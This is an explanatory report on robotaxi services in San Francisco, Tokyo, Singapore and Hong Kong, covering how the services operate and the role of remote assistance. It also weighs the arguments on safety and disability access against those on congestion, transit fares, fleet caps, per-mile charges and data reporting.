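# Robotaxis in Tokyo, Singapore, Hong Kong and the San Francisco Bay Area, and their effects on cities

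## What a robotaxi is and how a driverless service runs

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel, or one that a company is testing for that purpose. People book it through an app, as they would a ride-hailing car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, robotaxis are already an ordinary way to get around. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong are at an earlier stage, with cars on trial or services in preparation.

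### One ride

The passenger enters a destination and can book the trip only if the pickup and destination are both inside the service area, the mapped zone where the company offers rides. Dispatch software then assigns a car, which drives itself to the pickup, usually empty. Waymo passengers use the app to unlock the car, watch its driving in real time and reach customer support during the ride, according to Built In, a technology news site.

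The car relies on a map that the company made before service began. Waymo starts each deployment by mapping the city, and its cars use the map to track their position (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*). Software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It predicts where each is likely to move, chooses a path, and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator, repeating the process many times a second.

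After the drop-off the car may drive to another pickup, move to a district where the company expects bookings, park and wait, or return to the depot, where staff charge, clean and repair the fleet. Any mile without a passenger is an empty mile, including the drive to the pickup. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's California driving is empty.

### The staff behind the cars

When the software cannot work out how to handle a scene, such as a lane blocked in an unusual way, it sends a question to remote assistance, the control-centre staff who advise the cars. Waymo (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. A staff member looks at the car's camera views and answers, and the software uses the answer as one more input while it continues to drive.

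Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment, for 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people cannot steer 3,000 cars, so the robotaxis cannot all have hidden drivers. Human Progress, a website that publishes good news about technology, also concluded that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input, which may well be true, but the ratio of agents to cars does not establish it. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours a week, or roughly 106 seconds per ride. If an answer takes ten seconds, that staffing is consistent with one question per hundred rides or several questions in every ride.

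Only the number of requests would settle the matter, and the companies don't disclose it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies asked for the number refused to give it. Waymo has volunteered some related data, on stopped cars, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. But Waymo maintains that the equivalent data in its quarterly reports is confidential.

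Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice from a remote agent is that the car can reject it. This safeguard failed in one case that Markey's staff cite from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. If the connection is lost, robotaxis are usually designed to pull over and wait.

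Some calls for help come from outside the car. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer needed to move a Waymo car out of the way. The officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, took nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving with the company's help, and drove it into a parking garage, all in under three minutes, according to Waymo's account in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

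Some other firms let remote staff drive the cars, not just give advice. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that the Chinese operators Apollo Go and WeRide have remote staff work the controls. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule. A "driverless" trial by a Chinese firm may therefore have more people behind each car than a Waymo service does.

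### Level 4, and why a service has edges

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Many private cars now have Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed together while a human driver watches the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION* gives the example of traffic jam assist, where the driver must be prepared to take control at any time.

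From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3 a person must still take over when the system alerts them, but at Level 4 no one has to. FAME's *Level 4* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, includes the "fallback" in its definition, meaning that the system must also get the car to safety when something goes wrong. The system has to do both only within set places and conditions, called the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. Level 5 would remove these limits, but no robotaxi service has reached it.

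The limits exist because a company can vouch for its software only where it has tested it, and because stopping safely is harder in some places than in others. If the software can't handle a situation on a 25-mile-per-hour street, the car can stop at the kerb. On a freeway, stopping takes longer, the surrounding traffic is faster, and there may be no safe place to stop.

The limits on where a driverless service runs can change, as Waymo's did in the autumn of 2026. It had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including the Bay Area (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and within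 days Waymo stopped freeway trips in every other market too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall covered all 4,488 of its cars. For now, the remedy is to switch off their ability to drive on freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, compares this with a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year.

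Two weeks before the California order, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in the Bay Area and four other places, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The cars then lost access to the fastest roads within the service area, which makes long trips slower even where the app still offers them.

Weather also limits driverless service. To prepare its newest software for Denver, Waymo drove in winter conditions in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, according to Quartz (2026).

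### From mapping to paid rides

Companies approach public service in steps, and the order is much the same from city to city.

| Stage | Who is in the car | Who can ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping | A driver | Nobody |
| Testing with a safety operator | A person who can take over | Nobody, or company staff |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Nobody, or company staff as passengers | Company staff |
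| Rides for invited people | Passengers | Guests, chosen testers, people let in from a waitlist |
| Free public rides | Passengers | Anyone with the app |
| Paid public rides | Passengers | Anyone with the app, for a fare |

Firms skip or merge steps, and some keep a safety operator aboard even when the public rides. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company starts in a new city by comparing its software's driving with a proven baseline. It then adjusts for local differences, checks the result on the road and in simulation, and takes the safety operator out of the car. Waymo reached that point in Miami in November 2025. The Robot Report noted that the first passengers there were company employees, with the public to follow in 2026.

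A company repeats some of its earlier testing when it introduces a new type of car. Waymo had already removed the safety operator in several cities, but it put a specialist back in the car when it began running its software on the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

The word "launched" is ambiguous because people use it for any of the last three stages. San Francisco had a "Trusted Tester" programme for selected residents in 2021. Waymo dates the public launch of its rider-only service there to 2022, when riders still joined through a waitlist or as testers. The waitlist ended only in 2024. In Los Angeles, the service that started in March 2024 was for what Waymo (2024) called "select members of the public".

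The same thing happened in September 2026 in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo wrote in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) that it would gradually admit more riders as it worked toward opening to everyone. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* described a service that anyone could use, although it mentioned the gradual admission. The number of places also varies by source. Waymo counted 14 cities that month, while in mid-November, within a day of each other, Aguilar Prieto gave 13 operating areas and Potter gave 15 metro areas.

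A robotaxi ride may be free for legal as well as commercial reasons, because some regulators, including California's, let a firm carry passengers before they let it charge them. A launch date means little unless the reader also knows who could ride, whether they paid, and whether a safety operator was in the car.

### The companies

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and spent many years testing with people in the driver's seat (McCracken, 2025, *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities*). Its backers have valued it at $126 billion, but it does not yet look profitable. The Alphabet division that houses Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). People familiar with Waymo's plans told the news site Semafor that it wants 8,000 cars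 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The November recall covered 4,488 cars, and reaching the first target from there would take an increase of more than three-quarters in about a month. Waymo also lists Tokyo and London among its locations.

Apollo Go, known in Chinese as Luobo Kuaipao, is the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu. By October 2026 it had a presence in 30 cities, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's quarterly results. "Presence" is a loose term, since the report covers commercial driverless rides in Dubai as well as road tests in London and driverless testing on Hong Kong's Airport Island. Baidu gives a total of more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) of autonomous driving. This may not be directly comparable with the 271.3 million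 miles Waymo had recorded by June, because Waymo counts only rider-only miles, driven with no safety operator in the car, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Baidu does not label its total as restricted in this way.

WeRide and Pony.ai are also Chinese developers of self-driving systems. WeRide, founded in 2017, runs robotaxis without safety operators in Guangzhou, Beijing, Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and Pony.ai has taken part in tests near Hong Kong's airport. The remaining four firms contribute passengers, taxis or local knowledge. Grab, a Singapore company, runs South-East Asia's largest ride-hailing app. ComfortDelGro, a Singapore transport group, has the city's largest taxi fleet. GO runs a leading taxi-booking app in Japan, and Nihon Kotsu is one of Tokyo's biggest taxi operators.

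### Driving on the left

Traffic drives on the left in Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong, but on the right in the United States and mainland China, where Waymo and the Chinese firms gained nearly all their experience. Much of what their software has learned about junctions therefore has to be mirrored. The dangerous turn across oncoming traffic becomes the right turn, the nearest cyclists are on the car's left, and passengers must get out on the left to reach the pavement.

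The vehicle also needs work. Firms going abroad have mostly adapted left-hand-drive cars. In June 2026 WeRide, the vehicle maker Farizon and the Hong Kong coach operator Kwoon Chung announced a plan to develop a robotaxi designed for right-hand drive from the outset, including its sensor layout, decision software and passenger controls, according to Gasgoo's *Robotaxi Competition Heats Up with Push into Right-Hand-Drive Markets* (2026). Kwoon Chung's earlier pilot in Hong Kong used a left-hand-drive vehicle, so a trial does not require a purpose-built car.

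Outsiders have a harder time judging how long the software takes to adapt. Waymo wrote in 2025 that local peculiarities were "becoming fewer with every city", but those were all American cities, where people drive on the right.

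## The case for expanding robotaxis quickly

Advocates of rapid expansion begin with road deaths. They argue that people cause most crashes and that robotaxis crash much less often, so each month a city waits leads to more injuries. They add that driverless cars can run at night, serve outlying districts and carry people who cannot drive, that shared cars need fewer parking spaces, and that cities with ageing populations are short of drivers. Each of these claims depends on further assumptions, as some advocates acknowledge.

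### Each month of delay

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, made this case in a newspaper op-ed in July 2023. Thirty-seven people had died on San Francisco's streets in 2022, and more than 100 were dying every day on American roads. Mawakana called road safety "one of the most urgent public health crises today". A critic quoted the passage in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo and Cruise Are Driven by Money, Not Safety* (2023).

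Doctors have since taken up the idea. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin said in Connecticut Public's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025). In a *New York Times* essay that December, Slotkin compared Waymo's record with a drug trial. Researchers stop a trial early when the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and Slotkin thought the crash figures had reached that point, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, remarked that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". Slotkin says that nobody pays him for the advocacy and that he has no financial interest in any driverless-car company, according to Axios' *Doctors rally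 behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The drug-trial comparison is a weaker point, because trials assign patients to treatment at random and Waymo's trips were not randomly assigned.

In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol gathered 18 other clinicians, including a former US surgeon general, to sign Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*. The signatories cite 5.1 million crash injuries that needed medical attention in 2023. They want New York, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Washington State and Washington, D.C. to stop blocking robotaxis. Their main evidence is a study by Waymo employees, which found that the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

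The signatories concede that Waymo is the only company to publish the data they need, and that "not every autonomous vehicle system is equivalent". So they ask for mandatory crash rates per mile and for independent audits that check company figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. By that standard their argument supports Waymo in particular, and a city dealing with another company would need that company's figures first. Researchers at a Toronto hospital and university, who analysed federal data alongside Waymo's, reached a similar position. They see "tremendous potential" to prevent injury, given proper regulation, according to University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*

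Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, made a formal version of this argument in 2017. They used a computer model to compare allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In *The Enemy of Good*, they reported that waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run under any conditions they explored, and in some cases led to more than half a million additional deaths. The two policies led to similar numbers of deaths only if the cars could improve quickly without much driving in public, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

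Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, which is already within the range that Kalra and Groves described as nearly perfect. The case for expanding quickly now depends on that record carrying over to new cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% more in Austin. People drive on the right in all three of those cities, but on the left in Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

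Some writers argue for speed by counting the deaths they attribute to delay. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* ends with a call to put the cars on the road "as soon as possible". The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard* counts from January 2023 and applies an 85% reduction in injury crashes to Washington's road deaths. Prof G Media, a commentary outlet, published an estimate that a country with only Waymos would save more than 33,000 lives a year. A reader objected that the underlying statistics covered injuries rather than deaths, and that Waymo drives in a limited range of places. The writer agreed and called the estimate "back-of-the-napkin math".

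The 33,000 figure also assumes that robotaxis do all the driving, whereas a delay today holds back a small fleet. About 39,000 people die on American roads each year over roughly three trillion miles, or 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, crashes by human drivers would have killed three or four people over Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles. Crashes that cause injuries are more common, and Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer of them over that distance than human drivers would have had, or about three fewer per million miles. If that record held, a new service that drove a million miles a month would prevent about three such crashes a month. The delay would do more harm later, because a city that starts a year late may also reach a large fleet a year late.

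Part of the safety gain from robotaxis may come from the cars being newer rather than from automation. The average vehicle in the United States is more than 12 years old, according to the law-review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), and moving trips into newer ordinary cars could make travel significantly safer.

### Rides for people who cannot drive

Blind riders make the most concrete case for driverless cars. Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and lives in South San Francisco, often posts online about ride-hailing drivers who refuse to carry service dogs, although company policy requires them to accept the animals. Claire Stanley, who works for the American Council of the Blind, has had to "battle" for pickups with a guide dog in Washington, D.C. "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no," Stanley said in The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone*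 (2026). She also worries about being unable to see what a driver is doing. Many women consider driverless cars safer than cars driven by men.

Organisations of blind people have lobbied for expansion. In the National Federation of the Blind's *Waymo Advice Letter* (2024), its president backed Waymo's application to carry paying passengers in Los Angeles. The American Council of the Blind wants officials in Washington, D.C. to let Waymo operate there without a human operator in the car. In the Federation's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026), its president asked Congress for national rules, including a ban on requiring anyone in the car to hold a driving licence. Without such a ban, a state could legalise robotaxis and still keep blind people from riding alone.

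Waymo funds some of the groups that speak for it, including the National Federation of the Blind, whose Arizona conventions and Washington events it has sponsored. The sponsorship has not stopped complaints. In the Federation's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, a blind commuter in Phoenix praises an app feature that announces the direction and distance of the waiting car, but says Waymo has dropped them off in alleys, beside dumpsters and across a busy street from the destination. The commuter adds that blind riders cannot move the pickup point on the map by themselves, or use the car's touchscreen without sighted help. Without a driver, passengers can't be refused for having a guide dog, but they also have nobody to walk them to the door.

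A small but proper study has looked at robotaxis for older and disabled people. *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (Stopher, Magassy and colleagues, 2021) covers a six-month pilot in the Phoenix suburbs that ended in March 2020. Valley Metro, the regional transit agency, added Waymo's cars to RideChoice, which subsidises taxi and ride-hailing trips for disabled people and people aged 65 or over. The US Federal Transit Administration paid part of the cost. According to its *Valley Metro Fact Sheet* (2021), Arizona State University ran the evaluation and led the survey design, in collaboration with Waymo and Valley Metro.

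All the participants were volunteers who could walk. The researchers collected 51 survey responses before the pilot, 35 around its end and 39 two months afterwards. In the second survey, 59% said they were making more RideChoice trips than before. Participants also used Waymo significantly more than the other RideChoice cars between midnight and 6 a.m., which supports the claim about nights. Among those who had used both services, 70% strongly agreed that Waymo's was safe, compared with 29% for the ordinary rides.

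Several features of the pilot favoured Waymo. Its rides cost a flat $3, while other RideChoice trips cost $2 more for every mile beyond eight. Participants received incentives for riding as well as for answering questions, and they were younger on average than RideChoice's other customers. The 59% amounts to about 20 people, a number the Federal Transit Administration's summary of the study leaves out. Most importantly, a safety operator sat in every car, so the pilot could not test how riders would manage alone. It is still good evidence that cheap, comfortable rides get people out of the house more often.

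It also found a limit to the benefits promised to outlying districts. Some participants lived inside the service area but never used Waymo, at least partly because they wanted to go to places outside it.

Teenagers are the newest group. Waymo opened accounts for riders aged 14 to 17 in Phoenix in July 2025, and parents can follow each trip live (KJZZ, 2025). In September 2026 it began offering teen accounts in Nashville, from the age of 13. Uber has offered teenagers rides with human drivers since 2023 (Claims Journal, 2025), so they do not need robotaxis to travel independently.

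Waymo supports its claim about teenagers with a study of summer interns in Phoenix, run with the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley and the Legacy Institute. Waymo reports that access to its cars cut the share who felt stressed from 86% to 43%. According to ABC15's *Waymo rides aim to help Valley teens get to summer jobs*, the programme gave donor-funded rides to 20 teenagers, and its organisers planned to compare them with teenagers who lacked reliable transport. Waymo's announcement doesn't give the result of that comparison or the number of teenagers who answered. If the same teenagers answered both times, the percentages fit a group of seven or 14. Free rides to work with a human driver might have reduced their stress just as much.

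### Cheaper rides and the city

Funes would ride only in Waymos "if they didn't cost almost three times as much". On average, Waymo rides cost around 30% more than other ride-hailing services, according to The Star, partly because Waymo has about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, while Uber and Lyft have tens of thousands of drivers. Advocates see this as a reason to let the fleet grow. But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses money, so lasting fare cuts will probably require lower costs as well as more cars.

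Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, thinks robotaxi rides will eventually cost less than 60 cents a mile, which would open car travel to people who cannot afford a car. In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Best Case Scenarios*, he estimated that owning a modest new car costs about 60 cents a mile and ride-hailing costs $2.50 to $3. Robotaxis are expensive to build now, but a car with no driver needs no pedals, tilting mirrors or adjustable steering wheel, and software costs little to copy. O'Malley makes a moral case for the same point in *The social justice case for self-driving cars*, drawing on cheap ride-hailing in Kuala Lumpur.

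Templeton also argues that robotaxis could save time and land. Americans spend about 50 billion hours a year driving, by Templeton's calculation, compared with 240 billion hours doing paid work. In some cities, 60% of the land is used for cars, and shared cars could reduce the space needed for parking by moving on to another passenger after each trip. In *The Neighbourhood Elevator and a new vision of urban density* (2014), Templeton imagined robotaxis connecting a district's medium-height buildings the way lifts connect the floors of a tower, so that the district could work like a denser one.

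Cheaper rides will mean more driving, and Templeton does not see that as a problem. In a post about complaints over empty robotaxis, Templeton argued that an empty car is probably on its way to pick somebody up, which is how one vehicle serves many people in a day. Templeton admits in *Will Robocars be heaven or hell for our cities?* to having been guilty of utopian visions, and in *Robocars and Urban Planning* is confident of a huge effect on cities but finds its nature "much harder to predict".

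The benefits for land depend on people sharing the cars instead of owning them, but some of the keenest riders would rather own one. Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder and sometimes travels an hour across the bay to ride in a Waymo, told a *New York Times* reporter that he dreams of owning a driverless car.

The city also gains most if riders give up private cars. That is a bigger assumption in Tokyo than in Phoenix. Vital City, a New York policy journal, groups Tokyo with London as dense and rich in public transport, and passengers who leave a train for a robotaxi add a car to the road. Waymo says it wants to complement public transport, and in the Bay Area it now gives ride credit to people who connect its trips with buses or trains. The new trips in the Phoenix pilot helped people who had been stuck at home, but they also added car journeys.

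### Ageing cities

In Asia the case relies more on ageing populations. Waymo tells Singaporeans that its cars can give more independence to older people and to those who cannot or do not drive. The argument applies most clearly to Japan, where taxi companies struggle to recruit, because a robotaxi there could provide a trip that no driver was available to make. The job losses that worry the American doctors would matter less there, at least while the shortage lasted.

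Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, has argued that Japan's ageing population needs transport in rural areas as well as in big cities. Templeton expects robotaxis to reach rural areas much later than cities, so they may be slow to arrive in places with few other ways to get around.

Older passengers are also more likely to need a taxi driver who can fold a walking frame, lift a bag or help them to the door. The volunteers in the Phoenix pilot could all walk to the car. In a 2026 letter on the website of DREDF, a disability-rights organisation, US disability groups complained that a draft federal law on self-driving cars did not address access or safety for disabled passengers.

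## The case for limiting or managing robotaxis

Two groups object to rapid expansion. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers' groups, some city officials, and transport writers who would give buses, cyclists and pedestrians priority on streets want to keep robotaxis out or keep their numbers small. Transport planners and economists would mostly allow them under rules, charge them for driving empty, and tie them to rail and bus services.

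The two groups disagreed over a bill in Washington, D.C. In May 2026 three council members introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026), which would have allowed paid robotaxi rides with a limit on fleet size, a charge per mile and new funding for public transport. These terms cover nearly everything the planners ask for, but drivers and unions opposed the bill, citing safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) quoted the president of a Teamsters union branch, who said the bill came "at the expense of middle-class professional drivers". The local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*, quoted the presumptive next mayor, Janeese Lewis George, who called a rush to legalise "irresponsible" during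 a jobs crisis. The bill failed in committee in November (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

Some unions wanted a ban, but the machinists' union, IAM, asked for "strong guardrails that protect drivers", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Uber wants the law to require ride-hailing networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. Axios attributes this to Uber's wish to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead.

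Drivers worry mainly about what happens once the robotaxi fleet is large. Supporters of robotaxis reply that the threat to jobs is distant. The Innovation Majority, a newsletter that favours robotaxis, points out that drivers still earn money in San Francisco and Phoenix, and calls 200 cars a "rounding error" compared with the number of drivers in the District. That is fair for the first few years, but it doesn't address the effect of a large fleet.

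### Streets that cost nothing to use

Economists argue that street space is limited and each car slows the others, yet in most cities drivers pay nothing extra to use the streets at the busiest hour. The time drivers lose in traffic limits how much they drive, but an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to lose time. The company pays for electricity, wear and a little staff time, so keeping the car moving between customers can cost less than parking it. If fares also fall as far as advocates hope, passengers will take more car trips too.

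Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles empty. According to Hubbard, the share rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third, as miles with no ride assigned grew by half and the number of rides fell by 3%. Some of the increase may be temporary, because Waymo was adding cars, preparing new territory and recovering from an earlier pause in freeway driving. The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that industry insiders had promised empty driving would fall to very low levels, "but it's pretty clear that's not happening".

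Ordinary taxis drive empty about as much, according to the study that the same article covers, so robotaxis look worse when compared with buses. *Regulating Robotaxis* puts the average household car at 1.5 occupants. If a robotaxi carried that many passengers during 52% of its miles, it would average just under 0.8 passengers across all its miles, and a bus with 40 people aboard would carry as many people as about 50 robotaxis.

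Advocates answer that the fleets are too small to matter. In its 2026 *Testimony* on the D.C. bill, the think tank Institute for Progress cites a model in which four companies with 600 cars each make up less than 0.5% of the cars in the District at midday. But 2,400 cars are less than 0.5% only if the District holds more than 480,000 cars, a total that almost certainly includes parked ones. A working taxi adds far more traffic than a parked car, so robotaxis' share of moving traffic would be higher.

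### Lost fares

A bus costs nearly as much to run half full as full. When a passenger switches to a robotaxi, the transit agency loses the fare and saves almost nothing. If it then runs fewer buses, waits get longer and more passengers leave. A small loss can start this cycle where budgets are already tight.

Transit budgets are tight in the Bay Area. In November 2026 San Francisco voters approved a new parcel tax to keep Muni, the city's transit system, running, and voters in five counties passed a sales tax that will bring the region's agencies nearly $1 billion a year (Maxwell, 2026, *Voters Approve New Muni Tax and Nearly $1 Billion In Regional Transit*). Before the vote, a study projected that rush-hour delays on the Bay Bridge could more than double if the measures failed, according to a press round-up (Rudick, 2026, *Headlines, September 24*). The projection shows that trains and buses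 keep many cars off the bridge, but it isn't evidence that robotaxis caused the budget shortfall, and nobody seems to have published a count of the fares robotaxis have taken from transit.

*Regulating Robotaxis* recommends that cities concentrate transit spending on routes that carry many people and use robotaxis to help people with low incomes get around. Robotaxis would then serve the routes with few riders, where passengers would need a subsidy because a robotaxi ride costs much more than a bus fare.

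### Failures that arrive all at once

Robotaxis from one company share software, maps, a data network and a control centre, so one fault can stop hundreds of them together, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. They helped to jam the streets again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks.

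Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for statewide standards. He blamed much of the disruption on Waymo's cars and on gaps in state oversight, and cited reports that the manual overrides for police and firefighters "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The city's transport agency also apologised for its own failures that night, which included half-mile queues for buses. Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events and would work with officials on the lessons.

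Some residents want robotaxis off the streets during large events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who co-wrote *Regulating Robotaxis*, accepts this only as a temporary measure, because people such as janitors still need to get home in the middle of the night. He also called the jam a "red flag" because another could trap people or delay firefighters. Both concerns become more serious as more people rely on robotaxis.

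### Caps on fleet size

A cap on the number of robotaxis would hold down traffic, slow the loss of driving jobs and reduce the number of cars that one fault can strand. The D.C. bill first set the cap at 200 cars per company and let the transport department raise it. The version of 9 November kept that limit, added a citywide limit of 800 and required a new law for any increase (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs would keep a third or more of the cars off the road at any time.

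A cap can make the service worse even if it doesn't increase empty driving. The Innovation Majority argues that a small fleet spread over a whole city must drive farther to reach each passenger. But California's empty miles jumped while Waymo's fleet was growing, so a larger fleet doesn't reliably reduce empty driving. The stronger objection to caps is longer waits. The Institute for Progress says that a 200-car limit in Washington, D.C., would mean average waits of more than 30 minutes, and longer ones in the city's poorer eastern wards. It proposes a limit of 600 cars per company, which a company could exceed after meeting published safety and service targets. The waiting times come from an online model built by supporters of robotaxis, and D.C. has no robotaxi service to check them against.

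Singapore already limits the number of all cars through a quota, which avoids singling out one kind.

### Charges per mile

A charge per mile gives the company a reason to cut empty driving. The D.C. bill first set the charge at 15 cents a mile, and the November revision halved it to 7.5 cents. The Innovation Majority calculated that the original rate would add 75 cents to a five-mile, $15 ride, on top of 90 cents from the District's existing 6% tax on ride-hailing revenue. The 75 cents covers only the miles with the passenger aboard. At the empty share Waymo reported in California, a five-mile ride takes about 9.6 miles of driving, so the charge would be $1.44 at the original rate and 72 cents at the revised one.

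A flat per-mile charge costs a company the same whether or not the car is carrying a passenger. For the same total amount, charging only for empty miles would give companies a stronger reason to reduce them. It would also discourage companies from serving outlying districts, where the next passenger is farther away. The D.C. bill therefore paired its charge with a requirement to spread cars across all eight wards.

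Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* supports a mileage fee because robotaxis are electric and keep moving, so they pay neither fuel tax nor parking charges. A flat annual fee on electric cars would be the same for a household car that is rarely driven as for a taxi that drives all day.

The usual reply is that the charge should cover human drivers too. An empty Uber takes up as much road as an empty Waymo, and the Institute for Progress adds that taxing only robotaxis would steer passengers toward human-driven cars, which it considers more dangerous. The institute puts the District's petrol tax at about 1.4 cents a mile. The reply is right about congestion, and planners can accept it without giving up their argument.

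The revised rate would raise about $3.3 million a year if 800 cars each drove 150 miles a day. The bill gave transit half of what remained after administrative costs, a tiny amount compared with the Bay Area's new sales tax.

### San Francisco's tax on rides

San Francisco has taxed ride-hailing since 1 January 2020. The case for the tax rested on research by the city's transport authority, SFCTA, which estimated that ride-hailing cars caused more than half of the growth in congestion between 2010 and 2016. The city needed the state's permission to introduce the tax. The California Legislature's *CA AB1184* allowed a tax of up to 3.25% of fares, or 1.5% for shared rides, and covered driverless cars years before they carried paying passengers. City leaders drafted the tax measure with Uber and Lyft, and voters passed it in November 2019.

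The San Francisco Treasurer & Tax Collector applies the tax to the part of the fare earned inside the city. The tax on a $20 solo ride is 65 cents at the full rate. The 2019 plan gave electric cars the lower rate for five years, so Waymo, whose fleet is electric, had reason to expect a discount only until the end of 2024.

The tax raises money for transit and safer streets, but it does little about empty cars because it applies only when a car carries a passenger. The rate is also the same at 3 a.m. as at 5 p.m. If competition drives fares down, the tax per ride falls too, at the same time as cheaper rides would be adding traffic. The per-trip fee that D.C. business groups preferred to a mileage charge would also not charge for empty driving.

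### Road pricing and kerb fees

Road pricing charges every vehicle, with or without a human driver, for using busy streets at busy times. Most economists' reasoning supports it because it charges for the delay itself. The Institute for Progress also supports it, and thinks robotaxis will make it easier because their sensors can measure congestion as it happens. Singapore has charged drivers this way for decades.

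Elsewhere, road pricing tends to fail before it starts, because it charges voters for driving they now do for free. Early in 2026 California was only studying whether a mileage fee could replace its petrol tax. Streetsblog California's *Another Conspiracy Theory, This One Around a Vehicle Miles Tax* (2026) describes the outrage that followed claims that a new tax was imminent. A city that waits for road pricing may wait a long time, which is the best argument for a narrower charge on robotaxis now.

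Kerb fees would charge cars based on where and how long they stop. They could discourage cars from stopping in bus stops and cycle lanes to pick up passengers, and parking meters already charge for kerb space in a cruder way. A high kerb fee on its own would send empty cars back into traffic to avoid it, so a city would have to set it together with the charge for driving. The fee would also need an exemption for disabled passengers, who take longer to board.

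### Data

These charges work only if the city knows where the cars go. The D.C. bill would have required quarterly figures that separate miles with a passenger, miles to a pickup and miles spent repositioning, and would have given the transport department five business days to publish them. Both sides like this measure best. The Institute for Progress praised it, along with a requirement to report potholes that the cars' sensors detect.

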